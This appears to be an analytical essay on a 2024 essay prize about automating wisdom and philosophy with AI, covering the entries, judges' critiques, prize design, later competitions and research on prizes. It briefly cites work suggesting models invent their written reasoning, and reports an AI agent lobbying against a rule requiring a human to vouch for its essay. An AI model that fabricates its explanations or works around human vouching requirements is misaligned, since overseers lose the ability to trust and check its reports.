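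The models' humility scores on the questionnaire didn't predict their consistency, but this is weak evidence, because scores that vary so little (a standard deviation of 2, against 8 for the experts) can't predict much. The experts' scores varied more and didn't predict consistency either. So a developer who trained a model to score well on such a questionnaire would have little reason to think its decisions had improved.

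### Datasets of mistakes

Recchia, in *Should we just be building more datasets?*, leaves aside what wisdom is and asks which skills help people avoid large errors. The essay proposes collecting examples of those skills in many fields, then using them to train or prompt models. The skills include:

- finding false statements;
- spotting arguments that mislead without containing any, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts;
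- recognising that an argument has gone wrong somewhere, even if you can't find the place;
- noticing a plan's harmful side effects.

AI Impacts' summary adds task decomposition, which means breaking a large task into smaller ones.

The third skill is the closest to the organisers' idea of a plan whose steps all look clever but whose result defeats its purpose. Recchia gives the example of checking the solution to an equation by putting it back into the original. If the two sides don't match, there is a mistake somewhere. To get training data, researchers could ask a model to slip subtle errors into arguments known to be correct, and keep the altered arguments that fool the model itself. They could then teach the model similar checks. For side effects, Recchia imagines business plans with a hidden catch, such as one that involves buying nearly the whole world supply of a mineral needed for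 cancer treatment.

Recchia wants to know whether training a model to find mistakes in some fields makes it better at finding them in others. If a model learned to find mistakes in mathematics but not in philosophy, people would need to know that before relying on its criticism of philosophical arguments.

Nguyen sympathised with the proposal but thought it neither original nor detailed enough. It hadn't addressed whether more data can improve wisdom, and anyone carrying it out would have had to work out from scratch what to put in the datasets. (Recchia added more ideas to the final version.) Saad was more enthusiastic, partly because philosophers could already help build such datasets.

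Recchia was building such datasets at the time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long answers, some correct and some flawed. Experts checked the reasoning and in most cases marked or described the errors. The team gave the answers to eight language models from 2024 and 2025 and measured whether each model could tell flawed answers from correct ones and whether it could name the same error as the expert. A Claude model judged whether the model's description of the error matched the expert's.

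The table shows how often the best model and the human experts named the right error:

| Where the error was | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Sentences about Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
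| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most relevant to wisdom, because readers can't tell from the conclusion that anything is wrong. The best model did better than the human programmers but still missed most of the errors. Some of the cases may be ambiguous, since the programmers often disagreed with one another.

GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed answers to hard science questions, but worse at identifying the errors in them. This matters if people rely on a model's criticisms, because a model that correctly rejects an answer but misidentifies the error could lead them to fix the wrong step.

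Recchia and colleagues tested models but did not train any on the datasets, so the essay's main question remains open. When the models had to name errors, the ranking of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini reversed between coding and science. This is a discouraging hint that finding mistakes depends heavily on knowing the field, and none of the datasets covers philosophy.

Recchia also discusses a danger in the proposal. If a little training is enough to bring out a skill, Recchia thinks the model more or less had it already, so the skill was already available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. But Recchia would worry about a dataset that made a model much better at planning in general, because that would add a new ability.

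### Deduction across contexts

Nguyen had the same worry about Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel's essay, which tries to identify the skill that language models need for philosophy. They call this skill cross-context deduction, which roughly means drawing a conclusion from premises that the model has not encountered together. Suppose a model has read in one document that every member of a committee signed a letter, and in another that Jones was on the committee. It may fail to conclude that Jones signed, even though the inference is easy when the two facts appear together. Popper and von Stengel expect this to be the hardest sort of inference for language models, and suggest tests and training methods for it.

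Manley had three objections:

1. "Deduction" has two meanings in the essay, reasoning from the general to the particular and reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. These come apart. "Socrates is human, therefore something is human" is certain but starts from a particular case, while applying a statistic to one patient goes from the general to the particular without being certain.
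2. There is nothing especially deductive about philosophy. You can usually rewrite a philosophical argument so that its premises guarantee its conclusion, but then the premises become easier to doubt.
3. For humans, a "context" in the essay is something like a field of study, but for a language model it is the text the user has supplied. People may well do philosophy by combining ideas from different fields, but it doesn't follow that a model needs to combine facts from different texts.

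The third objection is the most serious, because without that link the essay has described a useful skill but not a philosophical one. Nguyen thought the skill was distinct enough for practical purposes, whatever it is called. She guessed that training it would advance dangerous capabilities more than the gain in philosophy would justify. A model that can connect facts from scattered documents might be better at ethics, but it would also be better at working out how to make a weapon from papers that are harmless on their own. The contest had faced this difficulty with differential technological development from the start.

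Three more runners-up are about AI that thinks for itself. Jacob Sparks argues that a good general AI must be able to reason morally and step back from its own motives, which takes more than making morally correct decisions. Nguyen strongly disagreed with his view that reinforcement learning (training by reward) was a promising way to develop these abilities. Jimmy Alfonso Licon argues that philosophers who care about finding deep truths should help build artificial philosophers, who will eventually be better at finding them. Maria Avramidou uses examples from evolution to argue that AI systems need not become selfish as their values drift, though Nguyen doubted that the evolutionary arguments apply to AI.

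### Tools for human thinkers

Richard Yetter Chappell and Maximilian Noichl both want AI to map what philosophers have written. Yetter Chappell's "PhilMap" would place every paper in PhilPapers, a large database of philosophical work, according to what it contributes and which papers it cites. Readers could quickly see where the main disagreements in a debate lie and which objections nobody has answered. Philosophers could then earn credit for filling a real gap rather than for getting a paper past referees. Yetter Chappell would combine the map with a system in which reviewers assess papers after publication.

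Noichl built a small prototype that maps some of the literature on the philosophy of AI. He argued that even if language models like those of 2024 couldn't write philosophy worth reading, they could handle language well enough to organise what others had written. Saad saw the prototype as a kind of proof of concept for Yetter Chappell's proposal. Nguyen liked both entries, but thought Yetter Chappell's wasn't especially relevant to making advanced AI go well.

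Manley gives Yetter Chappell's map as an example of a system that needn't be philosophical itself. That is true of a map that shows which papers discuss the same question. But to mark an objection as unanswered, the AI has to judge whether any of the published replies answers it, and philosophers often disagree about that. Making the map more useful therefore requires the AI to do more philosophy.

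Paal Fredrik Kvarberg's tool for individual arguments would use AI to help people build Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link claims by how probable each one makes the others. Say you and a colleague both give a new policy a 50% chance of working, and then a pilot scheme succeeds. You think a success was 80% likely if the policy works and 40% likely if it doesn't, so you should now be 67% confident. Your colleague agrees with the first figure but puts the second at 70%, and so should be only 53% confident. The network shows that you disagree only about how often pilots succeed when a policy doesn't work, and you can look that up. Kvarberg had already built prototypes and run experiments with them. Nguyen admired that but doubted that the tool would have much impact.

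Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley want organisations that advise governments, such as RAND, to start building AI advisers that answer the questions officials should have asked as well as the ones they did. The AI would at first mostly summarise what human experts think, then guide their discussions, and eventually it might largely replace them. Nguyen agreed that the area was very important but thought the proposal was not very new, and not concrete enough to make the work much easier. Manley counts this proposal, too, as a way of supporting human reasoning, though by the last stage officials would be relying on the AI's own judgement.

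Jordan Arel proposes a similar transition inside a research organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival. Its staff would set up workflows, sequences of instructions that take a language model through a task step by step, and hand over more of the work as the workflows improved. Nguyen thought the scheme reasonable but vague. Arel argues that such a system would be unusually easy for people to follow, because everything outside the underlying model would be in ordinary language. But this, like Delaney's plan, depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it actually reaches its answers, and Johnson and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that models make up their explanations.

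## Whether an essay prize can start a research area

The 2024 competition was a field-seeding prize, meant to draw people and ideas into a question that few were studying. Some other prizes reward a specified result, such as the £20,000 the British government offered in 1714 for an instrument that could measure longitude. Others honour work that people have already done, as the Fields Medal does in mathematics. The competition's organisers could hardly specify a result, since they wanted entrants to help work out what a good one would be.

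AI Impacts wrote that the contest's greatest success would be to spark further thought and help these areas get established "a little earlier than they might otherwise have done". Signs of that could include new people, usable ideas, follow-up work and funding, but it is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the contest. If a winner would have written the same essay for a blog and then built the same tool, the contest only helped people find the essay.

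### The design and its costs

The organisers left the subject open. When someone on LessWrong asked Cotton-Barratt for examples of what he was looking for, he declined, partly because he didn't want entrants to read too much into them. The essays varied widely, from growth models to evolutionary biology, but Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of the judges, noticed questions in the announcement, especially under "Thinking ahead" and "Ecosystems", that none of them seemed to address directly. One of these, among the most practical on the list, was what proofs or track records people would need before they could correctly trust an AI's advice. The top four entries did cover all the categories, though apparently not every question in them.

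The prize fund came to about $278 per entry. If an entry took 20 hours, the average return was about $14 an hour, so most people probably had other reasons to enter. Astera's 2026 essay contest, *Identifying Systemic Bottlenecks to Science*, awarded $90,000, or about $481 for each of its 187 public submissions. Astera published links to all of them. AI Impacts linked to the winners and said many of the other essays contained something valuable, but readers will have trouble finding those.

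The organisers gave ten of the winners only $500 each. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) tested the effect of spreading prize money like this, using a 54-hour software contest in Mexico for 184 people, who entered alone or in teams. They randomly assigned some to compete for a single $15,000 prize and others for ten prizes totalling the same amount, from $6,000 down to $600. Similar shares submitted a project (33% with one prize and 30% with ten), but judges ranked the single-prize projects almost 25% higher for novelty.

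The experiment is only weak evidence against small prizes. Participants signed up before they knew what the prizes were, so it couldn't show whether ten prizes attract more people than one, which is what someone trying to start a field most needs to know. It also produced only 42 submissions.

The organisers added six of 2024's ten small prizes after the deadline, so those six couldn't have attracted anyone and could only encourage the people who got them.

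In 2026, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) opened a competition for ways of using AI to investigate difficult questions, such as where COVID-19 came from. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, FLF set aside about $200,000, said it would rather give a few large prizes than spread the money out, and estimated a 75% chance that an entry winning $50,000 would lead to an offer of further paid work. By contrast, the 2024 organisers had offered only to contact promising entrants, which costs much less but doesn't support them financially while they develop an idea.

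AI Impacts published the judges' criticism of the winners along with their praise, and called this an essential part of the competition. Publishing both helps readers who might otherwise treat a $6,000 prize as a guarantee of quality, and shows future authors what the judges value. But the judges mostly commented on the original versions. According to an editor's note, Thane Ruthenis fixed some of the problems in the second-prize essay, but the editor doesn't know how much the judges would still object to, and readers can't easily tell either.

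The revision round was probably the best part of the design. Linh Chi Nguyen found it hard to remember what was in Rudolf Laine's essay, because the parts didn't fit together well, and suggested splitting it. Laine and Chris Leong split their essays, and Jacob Sparks reframed the section on training methods that Nguyen had criticised. Laine later called it a great luxury to get pages of probing questions, and wished there had been more time to deal with them.

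Giving this feedback took up the judges' time and helped delay the results by more than two months. Bradford Saad managed to comment on only some of the winners. The feedback also went to people who had already won, though someone with a good idea and a weak draft might have gained more from it. FLF let entrants submit a plan or early draft four weeks before the deadline and promised to tell them whether it looked on track for a prize. That helps more people, but judges have to read a lot of unfinished work.

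### The judges' verdicts

Stuhlmüller's reaction to the entries was "Wow, this area really needs a lot of work". He wanted work on the subject to improve the concepts people use, be soundly reasoned, and have some connection with experiments, observations or things people have built. By his estimate, the essays had 1 to 1.5 of these three features on average. They didn't all have the same ones, so he saw nothing in the subject to prevent someone from combining them. He suggested taking any of the essays and developing it where it is weakest. Someone could, for example, look for data on how quickly real knowledge goes out of date and put the figures into Laine's growth model.

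He also described how such work could have an effect. As chief executive of Elicit, he regularly asks himself which kinds of reasoning are most worth advancing, and he knows other founders who are open to changing their plans in response to arguments. So a good essay might change what one company builds, even if no academic field forms around it.

Saad had expected big theoretical insights into automating philosophy to be extremely hard to find, and the entries made him more confident of that. They also made him more optimistic about narrower theory and about practical work. He had been somewhat sceptical that automating wisdom was a fruitful line of research, but he came to think it deserved at least more than the very little work it was getting.

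He would like senior philosophers who have worked in several areas, such as David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson, to work on the foundations with AI researchers. He would be more excited to see non-philosophers and early-career philosophers do something narrower or more applied, such as building tests of philosophical reasoning or showing in a toy experiment how an AI's philosophical mistake could lead to catastrophe.

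The contest wasn't well suited to this division of labour. A three-month competition with a $10,000 first prize is unlikely to tempt a famous philosopher into foundational work, and an essay is an awkward way to present a dataset or an experiment. More than half the prize money, $13,000, went to the broad conceptual essays by Laine and Ruthenis. Nguyen had reservations about both because work of this kind takes a relatively long path to any practical effect. But Saad himself nominated Laine's essay for a top prize, so he evidently didn't want to reject good theory just for being ambitious.

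### What came afterwards

Leong's later work is the most clearly connected to the contest. In a comment under AI Impacts' announcement of the winners, Leong invited readers to join a related project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do AI safety research. Three people worked on the project with Leong, who started the *Wise AI Wednesdays* series to share what they had written and to help turn wise AI advisers into a subfield of AI safety. In one instalment, Leong reposted the contest's original announcement, thinking it would be a shame if people forgot its research questions.

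Leong's project is what a prize meant to start a research area is supposed to produce, although on a very small scale. Leong might have done the work without the contest, but the project did grow out of the prize essays.

The case for crediting the contest with Gabriel Recchia's datasets is weaker, because his project was already under way when the final version of his essay came out. Paal Fredrik Kvarberg had also built prototypes before the judges read his entry. The prize didn't start either project, though it may have brought them some attention.

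Much more money has since gone into AI that helps people reason. In 2025, FLF's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, so even the smallest was as large as the 2024 prize fund. Leong had expected that persuading funders to support related work would take a lot of effort, but that May cited the fellowship as a sign that they were keener than that. Leong now put more time into building up the field.

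The contest may have helped to create this interest, but the timing is equally consistent with funders noticing for themselves that language models had become useful. FLF's announcement of the fellowship doesn't mention the contest. Stuhlmüller is a personal connection between the contest and FLF's 2026 competition, for which the foundation thanks him, among others, for contributions and feedback. But he had founded a non-profit to work on AI and wisdom before large language models came along, so his interest in the subject predates the contest.

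FLF's competition does ask for some of what he found missing in 2024. Its *Judging Criteria* tell judges to try a method on a question they are curious about and compare the result with what ordinary AI research tools produce. An essay about wisdom is much harder to test this way.

*New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the foundation Good Ventures gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a new research group, more than 200 times the 2024 prize fund. The group will mainly do philosophical research on the challenges of very powerful AI. That work is philosophy about AI, so the grant should not count as funding for getting AI to do philosophy.

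### The AI Philosophy Competition

Two years after the 2024 contest, a philosophy competition required entrants to have AI do most of the writing. *AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) invited up to three essays per entrant on any philosophical topic. Entrants could guide the AI but had to report how they had produced each essay. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

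The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The judges include Hilary Greaves and David Chalmers, whom Saad had wanted to see working on automated philosophy. Forethought, which publishes Cotton-Barratt's work, is funding the contest. This links the people involved, but Goodsell and Thornley don't mention the 2024 contest in their announcement.

The organisers of the 2026 AI philosophy competition want to find out how good AI is at philosophy, one of Cotton-Barratt's questions in 2024. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) was ambivalent about the contest. It called the judges good but suggested that they leaned towards fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. Entrants can also choose whichever topics AI handles best.

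A harder problem is that entrants also choose which essays to send. Suppose you have a model write 300 essays, read them all and submit the best three. If one wins, that shows the model can occasionally write a good essay and that you can recognise one. An honest report on methods would disclose the other 297 to the judges. But the competition can't measure how good a typical AI essay is, and its pool has no human-written essays for comparison.

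One would-be entrant objected to a different rule, which required a human "custodian" to submit its essay. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email from an AI agent calling itself Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had no custodian. Clips argued that the results would show only what AI does "when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank and found this part of the argument muddy. Judges can still assess essays under this rule, but they see only essays that a person was willing to put their name to.

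In 2027, the Marc Sanders Foundation will try another approach by adding a one-time prize for philosophy of mind essays in which authors may use AI, alongside its usual prize in the subject (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Authors must remove anything that would reveal whether AI helped them, or which model did, so judges can't mark an essay down just because AI wrote some of it. But readers wouldn't learn much about AI from a win unless the author later explained who had done what.

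### Research on other prizes

Prizes in general seem to be associated with growth in research topics. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics its winner was known for, usually those on which the winner had published at least ten papers. They matched each of the 11,539 resulting topics with five from the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown at the same rate, on six measures, in the ten years before the prize.

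Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were ahead on all six:

| Measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who stayed with the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Star scientists from across the discipline | 47% |

Extra funding doesn't seem to explain the lead. Jin and colleagues looked at 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that funding stayed about the same after the prize. Growth was greater when the prize was for recent work, belonged to a single discipline or came with money. The 2024 contest paid prizes for recent work, so this finding is mildly encouraging.

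This evidence is only mildly encouraging because prize committees don't choose topics at random. They may notice that a topic is about to grow quickly, perhaps because of a new instrument, before its growth figures change. Jin and colleagues describe their tests as non-causal for this sort of reason. Even if the prizes did cause the higher average growth, about 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

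These were also established topics with ten years of papers to compare. Automated wisdom had almost no literature in 2024, so nobody could match it with similar topics that way. If a topic produces five papers a year, a 40% boost is two more papers a year, which is too few to tell whether a prize caused them.

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, had a better way to deal with selection. They studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which gave 1,986 awards among 15,032 competing inventions between 1839 and 1939. The society usually offered prizes for the machines it most wanted improved, which inventors may have been about to improve anyway. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated the prizes on a fixed three-year cycle, from tillage to harvesting to preparing crops for market. Inventions were unlikely to follow that cycle by chance, so if patents in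 a category rose when its turn came, the prizes were probably responsible.

They did rise, and the effects of money and gold medals were even larger in the rotation years than over the whole period. Brunt and colleagues found little sign that inventors were just switching from one kind of machine to another. Medals mattered more than money, which on average covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine. An inventor could use the society's approval to sell many more machines. If essay writers are similar, the public recognition in 2024 may have been worth more to them than the $278.

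The comparison is limited because the society could test a harvester on a farm, and there is no similar test for a definition of wisdom. The society's winners also had an existing market for their machines, while someone who writes a good essay on wise AI still has to find an employer or a funder.

Entrants also select themselves. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from Britain's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that people with commercially valuable inventions typically took out patents and ignored the prizes. That society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose, whereas the agricultural society let them have both. The 2024 contest was closer to the agricultural society, because it accepted work that authors had already published that year. But someone with a promising design for a wise AI adviser could still have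 started a company instead of writing the essay.

To measure what a contest like this achieves, a funder could list neglected topics, choose some at random for a prize, and count the new people and projects in all of them a few years later. A clear answer would require many topics, and at $25,000 per prize the test would soon cost more than most funders want to spend on finding out whether essay prizes work.

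Holding the contest again would be simpler. In 1877 the agricultural society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, tested the entries in a field, and decided none was good enough. It kept the competition open, and in 1878 gave the medal to an improved version of a machine that had failed the year before. Stuhlmüller's advice to take an existing essay and work on its weakest side would suit a second round, because authors could enter improved versions of earlier essays and judges could see how much the ideas had developed.
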